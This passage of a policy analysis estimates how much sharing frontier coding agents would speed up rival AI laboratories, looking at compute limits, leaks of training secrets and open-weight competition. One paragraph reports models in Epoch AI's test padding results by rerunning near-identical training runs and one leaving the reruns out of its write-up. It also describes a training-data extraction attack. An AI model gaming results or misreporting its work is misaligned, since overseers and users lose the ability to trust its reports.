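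Unlike a worker, a laboratory can also hire. In Claude Code sessions, one request from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. A small group of experienced researchers could therefore direct much more work than before, and would need fewer junior staff to do it. A lagging laboratory might gain more from recruiting ten such people than from giving agents to another hundred beginners, provided the ten had time to check the agents' output.

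### What holds each recipient back

The near-frontier rival already has strong researchers, and judging by the Claude Code figures, any remaining gap in expertise would probably make little difference to how well they use an agent. Agents would save them time in the build phase and in cluster upkeep, but a shortage of chips holds them back in the run phase. They may also struggle in the analyse phase when they have to project a result from small models to a scale they have never trained at, which depends partly on know-how that other laboratories keep secret.

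In the state with a small AI sector, agents would help most with building, where its engineers start from a low base. The decide phase would then be the first to limit the state's progress. Like the weaker owners in Kenya, an inexperienced team could get good and bad suggestions from the same model and choose a bad, generic one, such as training a general-purpose model from scratch when adapting an existing one would serve the state's hospitals better. Design and analysis would be the next constraints, because few people could tell a fair test from a flawed one. The state's university cluster would also limit the run phase. Even a good result would have little effect on frontier development, because the state has no large training run to use it in.

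Some of this would improve with practice. In METR's survey of technical workers, those with more experience with AI tools reported larger gains, and any team can acquire that experience. Judgement about which research is worth doing probably takes longer to develop. If the state began to recruit experienced research leads and buy chips in bulk, its access to coding agents would matter much more to a provider.

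A provider can reasonably start by assuming that the rival's gain in researcher output will be close to its own, before allowing for the rival's shortage of chips. If both sides sped up by the same proportion, the lead in months would change as it would have if neither had used AI. In that case, sharing the model would not help the rival catch up, but the provider would give up the extra lead it could have built by using the model alone.

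## How far scarce compute limits the gain

The assumption that a rival would gain equally ignores its shortage of chips. Researchers can't know whether a new training method works until they train models with and without it and compare the results, which takes chips as well as people. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 per cent to the final training of models it released. The proportions at Chinese companies were similar. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink.

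AI agents multiply a recipient's labour but leave its stock of chips unchanged, so the benefit depends on how well labour can replace chips. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for AI and human effort. If chips become 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers' wages, the elasticity is the percentage by which a laboratory minimising its costs would increase its chips per researcher. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above one, like butter and margarine in Kwa's example, and complements if it is below one. At zero, they are used in a fixed ratio, like left and right shoes.

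### A model with two inputs

Greenblatt's rule, which turned researcher uplift into a research speed-up earlier, is the case in which the elasticity is exactly one:

research output = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

With the provider's labour and compute both set to 1, its pace without AI is also 1. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 raises that pace to 1.77, as before.

Without AI, a recipient with staff of the same number and quality as the provider's but a tenth of the compute would work at 0.1^0.45, or 0.35, of the provider's unaided pace. Access would raise this by the same factor of 1.77, to 0.63. To match the unaided provider, the recipient would need a 6.6-fold uplift, or nearly 19-fold if the provider also uses the model.

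In this model, a shortage of chips slows the recipient but doesn't shrink its percentage gain from AI. Access helps the recipient as much as having 3.6 times as many chips, which should concern a government that relies on export controls to keep those chips scarce. But the provider's compute is growing too, and Kwa estimates that compute is currently tripling every year. If the provider's compute tripled each year and the recipient's stayed the same, then after about 14 months the recipient with access would be back at 0.35 of the provider's unaided pace.

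The exponents are informed guesses. An exponent of 0.45 on compute implies that a laboratory with a tenth of the chips would work 2.8 times more slowly. In a similar calculation, the online post *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* guesses a slowdown of 2.5 times and derives an exponent of 0.4. The post says that a guess of 3 would change the results substantially, and a later edit withdrew the reasoning. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt's best guess is that making labour four times faster would make AI progress 1.75 times faster. The formula gives 2.14. Its figure may be higher because AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't provide.

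The exponents can also be estimated from spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a laboratory minimises its costs, the exponent on each input equals that input's share of the budget. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training frontier models. With an exponent of one third on labour, access would raise the recipient's pace only from 0.22 to 0.30, and the recipient would need a 100-fold uplift to draw level. This is a rough guide, because the estimate covers the cost of training models rather than of research alone, but it shows that the gain from access depends heavily on the exponents.

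### When labour is a poor substitute for chips

Suppose instead that the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight. The formula becomes:

research output = 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute)

For a laboratory with as much compute as the provider, an uplift of 2.83 raises output from 1 to 2 ÷ (0.353 + 1), or 1.48, a gain of 48 per cent. With a tenth of the compute, the same uplift raises output from 2 ÷ (1 + 10), or 0.182, to 2 ÷ (0.353 + 10), or 0.193, a gain of 6 per cent. Even unlimited AI labour could not raise the second laboratory's output above 0.2, because more labour does not reduce the 10 in the denominator, which is set by its compute.

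If this model is right, a provider could give its best coding agent to a rival short of chips and lose almost nothing. A state with a small AI sector would gain a larger percentage than the rival. If the state had a tenth of the provider's staff and a tenth of its compute, it would start at 0.1 of the provider's unaided pace and gain the full 48 per cent, because neither input would be scarcer than the other. That would bring it to only 0.15 of the provider's unaided pace.

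### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period, and the companies' use of compute per employee rose more than proportionally. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two good substitutes.

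Another version of the estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute, because a laboratory may have to train a model nearly as large as the one a method is meant for in order to test it. This version divides each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments the company could run. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The resulting elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

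The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Because this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also sensitive to their methods. When they calculated compute prices differently, it fell to 0.89, which implies complements rather than substitutes.

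Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes another candidate value from Epoch AI, 0.7, which is an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it offered this one only as a guide to what is common elsewhere in the economy.

The table applies each figure to the same two laboratories. They have equal staff and an uplift of 2.83, but the recipient has a tenth of the provider's compute. Paces are relative to the provider's pace without AI. The row for an elasticity of one uses Greenblatt's exponents, and the other rows give labour and compute equal weight.

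| Elasticity | Source of the figure | Gain with the provider's compute | Gain with a tenth of it | Recipient's pace, without and with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting experiments | 0% | 0% | 0.10, 0.10 |
| 0.5 | Illustration | 48% | 6% | 0.18, 0.19 |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 59% | 27% | 0.24, 0.31 |
| 1 | Greenblatt's rule | 77% | 77% | 0.35, 0.63 |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting compute | 83% | 142% | 0.46, 1.11 |

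The estimated gain depends on the choice of economic model. With an elasticity of zero, access adds nothing to the recipient's research, and with 2.58 it makes the recipient's research faster than the provider's unaided research. The row for zero also assumes that the recipient wants to train models as large as the provider's. If it trained models a tenth of the size, it could run as many experiments at its own scale as the provider runs at the frontier.

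Methods found in small experiments might not work on larger models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as a central question in the debate over whether software advances alone could make AI progress explosive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. A laboratory confined to small experiments could overlook such an idea.

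Measurements inside a leading company are unlikely to show which row is right. METR studied Anthropic between August and October 2026 and, according to Globaia's summary, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI. That suggests a gain of about 80 per cent from AI, close to the 77 per cent from Greenblatt's rule. But METR would not have been surprised by a total pace of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, a range that fits every row except the first. Those rows also differ much less for a company with many chips, such as Anthropic, than for a recipient with few.

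Later work has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that experimental compute alone drives better algorithms, mainly because this is plausible and simplifies their forecast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human researchers, but it leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research.

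In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a laboratory with as much compute as today's leaders but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects this laboratory to make much less progress should expect one with many automated researchers to make much more. This inference is weaker than it looks, because with an elasticity of 0.5, cutting the provider's labour to a tenth would reduce its output by 82 per cent, while multiplying its labour by ten would less than double it.

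A direct test would give better evidence of how far scarce compute limits the gain. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A provider could ask its own managers these questions before negotiating, though they would have to imagine working with a rival's chips.

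### Getting more from the same chips

The calculation so far assumes that agents only add labour. But they can also make each chip more productive by writing faster training code or choosing better experiments, which would help a recipient short of chips even if labour and compute were strong complements.

METR studied the NanoGPT Speedrun, the model-training contest it also used to test Mythos 5.1, and estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement in speed costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour. In preliminary tests published in July, AI agents were competitive with people only up to a total spend between nothing and $3,000, so they could find only the cheap improvements. Mythos 5.1 has since done markedly better than earlier models.

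The evidence on better experiments is stronger. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight research tasks, each with 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. The study then compared how much computing each needed to reach a given result. The best expert on each task scores 1, and a score of 2 means reaching the same result with half as much computing as that expert.

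Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 0.59 and 0.45, so they used the chip less well than the experts did.

If the 2.3 multiplier applied to a recipient's whole programme, a tenth of the provider's compute would do as much work as 23% normally does. With an elasticity of 0.5, access would then raise the recipient's pace from 0.18 to 0.43, rather than to 0.19. Under Greenblatt's rule, the pace would reach 0.91 rather than 0.63. There is probably little double counting here, because Kwa's 2.83 covers only the gain from producing more code. The provider could apply the same multiplier to its own larger stock of chips, so the recipient would not catch up if the provider also used the model.

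There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect in practice:

- **Scale.** The tasks ran on a single chip, one experiment at a time. A score of 2 therefore means finishing in half the time on the same hardware, which is not the same as needing half as many chips.
- **Feedback.** Every task had a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.
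- **Judging noise.** The strongest experts began by measuring how much repeated runs differed and then ignored any smaller improvement. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

A rival's researchers may also have less to learn than the experts did, because years of working with too few chips have given them a strong reason to choose experiments carefully.

Agents also waste chips when they manage the experiments themselves. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) had eight models run research tasks on simulated chips that replayed recorded training runs. The models used 52 per cent of the chip time for work needed to reach the answer and 22 per cent for unnecessary work, and left the chips idle for the other 26 per cent. In one task, Opus 5.5 had to decide which of nine optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, were worth adopting. Eight could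 be ruled out within half an hour of training, but Opus 5.5 ran all fifty training runs to the end. It reached the right answer in 19 hours, while a careful schedule would have taken four.

That run used about $2 of model time and would have tied up $520 of chip time. *TasteVal* would have missed part of this kind of waste, because Jaffe and Sherburn did not count time when the chip was idle. Pakhomov and colleagues chose tasks on which the waste persisted, so their percentages may not be typical. Their software removed more than 80 per cent of the extra time across five models. It makes the agent write a plan first, then runs the jobs in a sensible order and stops any that are no longer needed. The software is open source, so a recipient could use it with any model it had access to.

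More compute does not automatically help an agent either. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that moving OpenAI's Codex to much faster chips did not consistently improve the papers it wrote, because the limiting factor was poor experimental design. The projects were small, but the result suggests that a recipient without people who can design good experiments could waste much of even a modest cluster.

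### Labour that runs on the provider's chips

Hosted access also saves the recipient compute, because the agents' reasoning runs on the provider's chips and the recipient can keep all its own for experiments. If it ran an open-weight model on its own hardware instead, every agent would leave fewer chips for experiments. The compute involved is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

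The price of this labour gives a rough idea of how much compute the recipient is in effect borrowing. OpenAI's median researcher was spending $600 a day in August, which would rent ten H100s around the clock at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. If each of the 500 researchers in the earlier example spent that much, the recipient would in effect be renting 5,000 H100s every working day. The true figure would be smaller, since the public price also has to cover the provider's other costs and its profit.

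Paying for AI labour that runs on someone else's chips could be a bargain for a rival under export controls, which can't buy enough advanced chips at any price. Jaffe and Sherburn put an expert's salary at $119 an hour, so $600 buys about five hours of expert time. For a state with a small AI sector, 50 engineers using agents at the same rate would cost $7.5 million a year, and they would soon run out of chips for the experiments their agents proposed.

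These bills could rise quickly. According to Willison's description of OpenAI's chart, the median was about $150 a day in June, so a recipient that set its budget then could have paid for only a quarter of the August level of use.

The recipient can also use the provider's chips to save its own. When Jaffe and Sherburn raised Opus 5.0's reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest, its score rose from 0.58 to 1.29. The model reasoned more and needed less than half as much compute for its experiments. This is direct evidence that AI labour can replace some experimental compute, at least on small tasks with clear scores. It supports the lower rows of the table over an elasticity of zero.

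The exchange has limits. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) examined agents tasked with improving another model through further training. On easier benchmarks, extra reasoning brought notable gains, most of them early. On a hard mathematics benchmark, about 14 million additional tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) produced one more correct answer, which could have been chance. The agents had used the extra tokens to refine their initial strategy, but the task needed a different one.

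## Whether a model can pass on secret training methods

A recipient short of chips would gain a great deal from knowing which experiments it could skip. The provider's researchers often know this because they have already run the experiments, and much of a secret training recipe consists of what they learned. A hosted model could pass some of this knowledge to the recipient in three ways. It could repeat private facts from its training data, such as the mix of data used to train an earlier model. It could apply good practice absorbed from training on research work to the recipient's problem, without stating a secret. Or it could rediscover a method through reasoning and experiment. Separately, the recipient could train a new model on the hosted model's answers, which requires no research skill from the hosted model.

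### Repeating private facts

A model can pass on a secret only if the provider left it in the training data, the model memorised it, and a user can extract it and recognise it as true. Researchers have extracted memorised text from models. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages of training data from OpenAI's GPT-2. In 2023, a team that included Carlini asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually printed other text instead, and the team collected more than 10,000 memorised passages for about $200.

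GPT-2 learned from public web pages, and there seems to be no public case of a frontier model revealing its developer's secret training methods. A recipient would also struggle to tell a real secret from an invented one. Suppose the recipient asks what share of the provider's training text was computer code, and the model answers 18 per cent one day and 30 per cent the next. The recipient would have two guesses and would need chips to test them.

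A true answer could still be valuable. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as "figuring out how much code to put in the training mix". That work may produce a single number that anyone could use without further explanation.

### Epoch AI's test of rediscovery

Even if a provider kept every private document out of training, the model might still work out the same methods. Published methods are a poor test of this because the model may have seen them in training. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) withheld the new methods proposed in five conference papers and asked agents to beat strong human baselines on each paper's own measures, but a model trained after those papers appeared could have been trained on them.

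Epoch AI avoided the problem in October 2026 by choosing a method newer than the training data of the two models it tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5. The method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. Epoch AI gave each model a strong older method to beat, 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Each model had to think of a new technique, program it, run the experiments, interpret the results and try again.

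In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) scored Sol at 15 per cent of SDPO's gain and Fable 5 at 2 per cent. Owen and Bye (2026), in a summary with the same title, explain that Sol's technique reached 35 per cent on a generous reading. But the technique slowed training, and its score fell to 15 per cent when they compared the methods after similar training times. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying earlier methods. Owen and Bye treat Fable 5's technique as no improvement.

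Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), while Sol's write-up omitted them. A recipient with few experienced researchers might have adopted either technique and used scarce chips on it.

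By the time Epoch AI finished the write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several experiments went badly. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original SDPO's score.

The test covered only one method, and the agents worked without human help. A recipient's researchers could have told Fable 5.1 to keep going, or stopped Sol from rerunning the same experiment. Many trade secrets are probably also less inventive than SDPO. For example, an agent might find a better learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, by trying a range of values. Still, the test gives little evidence that a model on sale in mid-2026 could reconstruct a provider's best ideas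 on its own.

The SDPO case is better evidence of how a published method spreads than of whether a model can pass on a secret one. The SDPO paper came out in January, and by October customers could buy a model that would partly reproduce the method without being shown it. Astra never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Someone who had never heard of SDPO could have received a version of it from Astra and thought the model had come up with it.

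A model that suggests a published method reveals no secret, since the recipient could read the paper. But it might suggest a private method from its training data in the same way, as a sensible idea with no sign of its origin. The provider's monitors could read the whole exchange and not notice the leak.

### Absorbing good practice

The clearest example of a model learning good practice and passing it on comes from customer support. The assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied seems to have spread the best workers' habits. Those workers did not have to explain what they did well.

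A coding agent could learn from a provider's researchers in a similar way if the provider trained it on their sessions or used reinforcement learning on research tasks. Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. METR suspected that Anthropic had trained its models on tasks resembling the NanoGPT Speedrun. If so, Anthropic's customers now have access to models that have learned how to do well in that contest.

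Measuring whether a model can pass on secret training methods would require training one version on the provider's research work and another without it, then comparing how much each helps an outside team. No published test seems to do this. OpenAI has published results on how well its models predict its private code, and these may look like a substitute.

### OpenAI's record of predicting its own code

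*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the company's measurements of pretraining progress for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of the company's own code, which it had held out of the training data. The score, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, measures how poorly a model predicts each token from the text before it.

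The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.11 and 1.61, and the loss is 0.80.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. The typical probability of a correct token rose by about 2 per cent a year at the old rate and rises by about 17 per cent a year at the new one. The exact ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report,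 gives METR's range as four to ten times.

The change may be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small and that the company changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the score. He doubts that this explains the shape of the curve. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

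None of this shows that the models have learned OpenAI's secrets. The company held the sample out of training, so a good score does not come from memorising it. A model can improve by learning more about programming in general, since much of any code file is routine. The sample also stays the same from year to year, so a later model may have been trained on public papers about methods that were private when the code was written.

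Average loss is a weak measure of whether a model has learned a secret. In a hypothetical file of 1,000 tokens, five state a secret setting. If a model at first gives each of those five a probability of 1 per cent and then learns to predict them with certainty, its average loss on the file falls by 0.023. The loss would fall by the same amount if every token became 2.3 per cent more probable, even though the model would have learned almost nothing about the secret.

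The model also has the preceding code as context when it predicts each token. A recipient has no such code to give the model, and predicting the next line of OpenAI's program is much easier than describing the method to someone who has never seen it.

Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the record leaves out reinforcement learning. That is a serious gap here, because a model could pick up research habits at that stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Open-weight models show a similar pattern. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that even with loss held constant, their capability rises about half as fast as the open-weight frontier.

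The opposite mismatch has appeared in 2026, with loss falling suddenly but, Techkoll reports, no matching jump in two broad capability indexes from Epoch AI and METR. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, and that this can drive test results even when loss hardly changes.

The record may be better evidence of how much OpenAI has to hide. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute and data, would suggest a slowdown, so something else probably changed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, offers a mundane explanation that METR's analysis left out, which is that OpenAI struggled with pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied all the research it had accumulated in that time at once and scaled up. A METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz thinks more efficient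 use of compute accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

On either account, OpenAI now holds methods that rivals may lack. A recipient under export controls needs methods that save compute, so any leak would help it more than it would have a year ago.

### Why a written recipe may not be enough

A recipient that obtained one of these methods in writing might still fail to make it work. Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for what skilled people know how to do but have not put into words, sometimes because they do not realise it matters.

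In a classic 1974 study, Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser whose design was already in the scientific literature. None succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had built a working laser, and advice from a go-between who had never built one was not enough. For example, a circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to an electrode but not how long the lead between them can be, and a lead that was too long could stop the laser working.

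Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, based partly on interviews with American designers. The designers relied on computer simulations but needed judgement to know when to trust them, and newcomers took years to learn it from experienced colleagues. The Soviet Union took four years to test a copy of the American plutonium bomb even with a detailed description from spies, although much of that time went into producing the plutonium. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped for long enough, some of the designers' knowledge would die with them and a later programme would have to reinvent it.

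An American experiment in the 1960s is evidence for the opposite view. The weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. Within three years they had a design that the laboratory judged workable, though they never had to build it.

Machine learning has the same gap between published methods and practice. *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops* describes a small project that used SDPO, the method from Epoch AI's test. In SDPO, one version of the model acts as a teacher for another. Training worked properly only after the team stopped updating the teacher, because the method depends on a difference between teacher and student. The team also found that the design of the feedback mattered as much as the algorithm. Storing past experiments so the program didn't repeat them cut each training step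 from about 20 minutes to five.

Unlike a paper, a coding agent can help with this by reading the error log, looking at the training curves, changing a setting and running the job again. A visitor who had built a laser gave similar help in the laboratories Collins studied. The agent may be better able to help than the visitor was, because most problems in a training run leave a trace in a file, whereas a badly placed wire does not.

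But an agent that has only read about a method resembles Collins's go-between. Fable 5 had the SDPO paper and still fell short. Fable 5.1 had knowledge of the method but abandoned it after a few bad results, perhaps at the point where an experienced person would have checked the teacher. Training an agent on real research work would make it more like someone who had built the laser.

Experience matters more on large training runs. On a single chip, an agent can make up for missing experience by trial and error, as Opus 5.5 did in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. But some faults appear only when thousands of chips work together, and each failed attempt at that scale is expensive. Engineers at the leading companies have learned to handle such faults on runs that a near-frontier rival has never been able to afford. An agent that had absorbed their experience would be more useful to the rival than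 one that knew only published research. Anthropic's restriction on Fable 5 covers help with spreading a training run over many machines, so it applies here if the filter recognises the request.

In the state with a small AI sector, an agent could help engineers debug when they have no colleague who can, at least on a university cluster. Code that the agent has repaired will keep working after access ends, but the engineers may not understand why it works, as Balepur and colleagues found with students. They would then be unable to fix the next fault.

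### What a provider can leave out

Private facts are the easiest thing to withhold, because the provider can exclude internal code, memos and logs from its training data. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI kept its internal code out of that model's training data, though it did so to have a clean test. Excluding this material need not hinder the provider's own staff much, because they can put the relevant documents in the prompt, as Anthropic does in CoBench, without training the model sold to customers on them.

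In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material on dangerous biology out of the training data of small language models. The models did about as well as before on unrelated tests, and they still lacked the filtered knowledge after substantial further training on the subject. But they could use the information when it was in the prompt. By the same logic, leaving a secret training method out of a model's training data protects the method only until the recipient finds a description elsewhere.

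Good practice is much harder to leave out of the training data. A session in which a researcher debugs a training run also teaches the model to debug a hospital's database. A provider that dropped all such sessions would probably sell a worse coding agent. Dropping only the sessions about large training runs would weaken the agent less, because few customers need help with those.

### What is already public

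Some of what a model could reveal is already in technical reports. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the report on a pair of open-weight models, describes their internal structure down to the number and size of the components in each layer, and OpenAI has released the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The report describes the training data much more vaguely, as a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens. Microsoft AI (2026) described the reinforcement learning behind its model MAI-Thinking-1, which it designed to keep improving over many thousands of steps.

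Reports like these are more useful to a near-frontier rival, which has people who can fill in the gaps. They tend to omit the exact data mix and the long list of ideas that failed. A list of failures would save a recipient short of chips more compute than another architecture diagram.

Methods that a company keeps secret can spread quickly even without help from a model. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, recalls in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that OpenAI worked for years on models that reason before they answer. Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic had reasoning models within a few months of OpenAI's first release. McGrew also calls one of the next steps, letting such a model use tools, "pretty obvious".

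Rivals in that position gain a lot just from seeing that something works, because they can stop wondering whether to try it. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's loss record would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. Any laboratory that had decided pretraining was exhausted now has a reason to reconsider, whether or not it has access to OpenAI's models.

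## What closed models add to open-weight ones

A recipient that cannot use a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, can download an open-weight model instead. A provider can therefore withhold only the marginal uplift, which is how much more the closed model would help the recipient than the open-weight one.

Suppose a closed agent multiplies a researcher's labour by 2.8, about Kwa's figure for Anthropic, and the best open-weight agent multiplies it by 2.0. Switching from the open-weight agent to the closed one then multiplies labour by 2.8 ÷ 2.0, or 1.4. Greenblatt's rule raises labour to the power 0.55 to estimate research output, so the switch would make the recipient's research only about 20 per cent faster (1.4^0.55 ≈ 1.2). The gain over using no AI would be 76 per cent (2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.76).

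The 2.0 is invented, and there seems to be no published measurement of the real figure. The table shows how much the results depend on this figure. Its last column assumes that the recipient has as many researchers and chips as the provider, and that the provider uses the closed agent all year.

| Labour gain from the open-weight agent | Extra labour from the closed agent | Extra research output | Months that withholding adds to the provider's lead each year |
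|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 times | 1.76 times | 5.2 |
| 1.5 times | 1.87 times | 1.41 times | 3.5 |
| 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 1.20 times | 2.0 |
| 2.5 times | 1.12 times | 1.06 times | 0.7 |

A recipient with a tenth of the provider's chips makes less progress with either agent, so in the 2.0 case, withholding the closed agent would gain the provider about 0.7 months a year instead of two. If labour is a poor substitute for chips, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the closed agent would speed up that recipient's research by only 1.4 per cent.

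However, a recipient's open-weight agents can take up chips it would otherwise use for research. If they took up a fifth of its chips, its research output would fall by almost 10 per cent under Greenblatt's rule, and the closed agent's advantage would grow from 1.20 to 1.33.

### The best open-weight models in late 2026

In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) named four Chinese models among the capable open-weight ones: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Two stronger models have appeared since. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Amazon released Ergo, now the best American open-weight model, on 1 December.

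In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared closed and open-weight models on an index of general ability that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December, the leading closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo scored 323.

The gap between closed and open-weight models depends heavily on the task. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (the parts of a website or app that users see) within a day of its release in July. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out.

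Kimi K3 did far worse than the closed model Opus 5.5 at planning machine-learning experiments. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, it needed about five times as much compute as Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, and GLM 5.3 needed almost four times as much. GLM 5.3 did about as well as Opus 5.0, an older closed model, did on its lowest reasoning setting.

This difference could help a recipient more than the extra labour. Both open-weight models did worse than the human experts, so a recipient with good researchers would have them plan the experiments and have the open-weight agent do the programming. With access to Opus 5.5, it could delegate the planning too. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, against 1 for the best expert. If it kept that score across a whole research programme, Greenblatt's rule would give another factor of 1.45, raising the marginal uplift from 1.2 to about 1.75. The real gain is probably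 smaller, because the tasks ran on a single chip and had clear scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro may also have narrowed the gap.

Open-weight models are clearly cheaper to use. A Mozilla report, described in the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, found Chinese models drastically cheaper than the leading American ones. If a task can be scored reliably, a recipient could spend the savings on more attempts and keep the best result. This helps much less when someone has to read and judge each attempt.

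### Measuring the lag

To measure how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, researchers usually find the first closed model that reached the best open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 64 days after Fable 5.1 first reached the same level. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so figures taken on release days understate the usual lag.

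The range of three to eight months that Ferren cited in June for the Council on Foreign Relations is looser. It compares China's leading models with the most advanced American ones, whether or not the weights are open, and he did not explain how anyone had measured it. The other estimates cover different skills:

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Ferren, June 2026 | Leading Chinese and American models | 3–8 months |
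| Dborin, June 2026 | Average over 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
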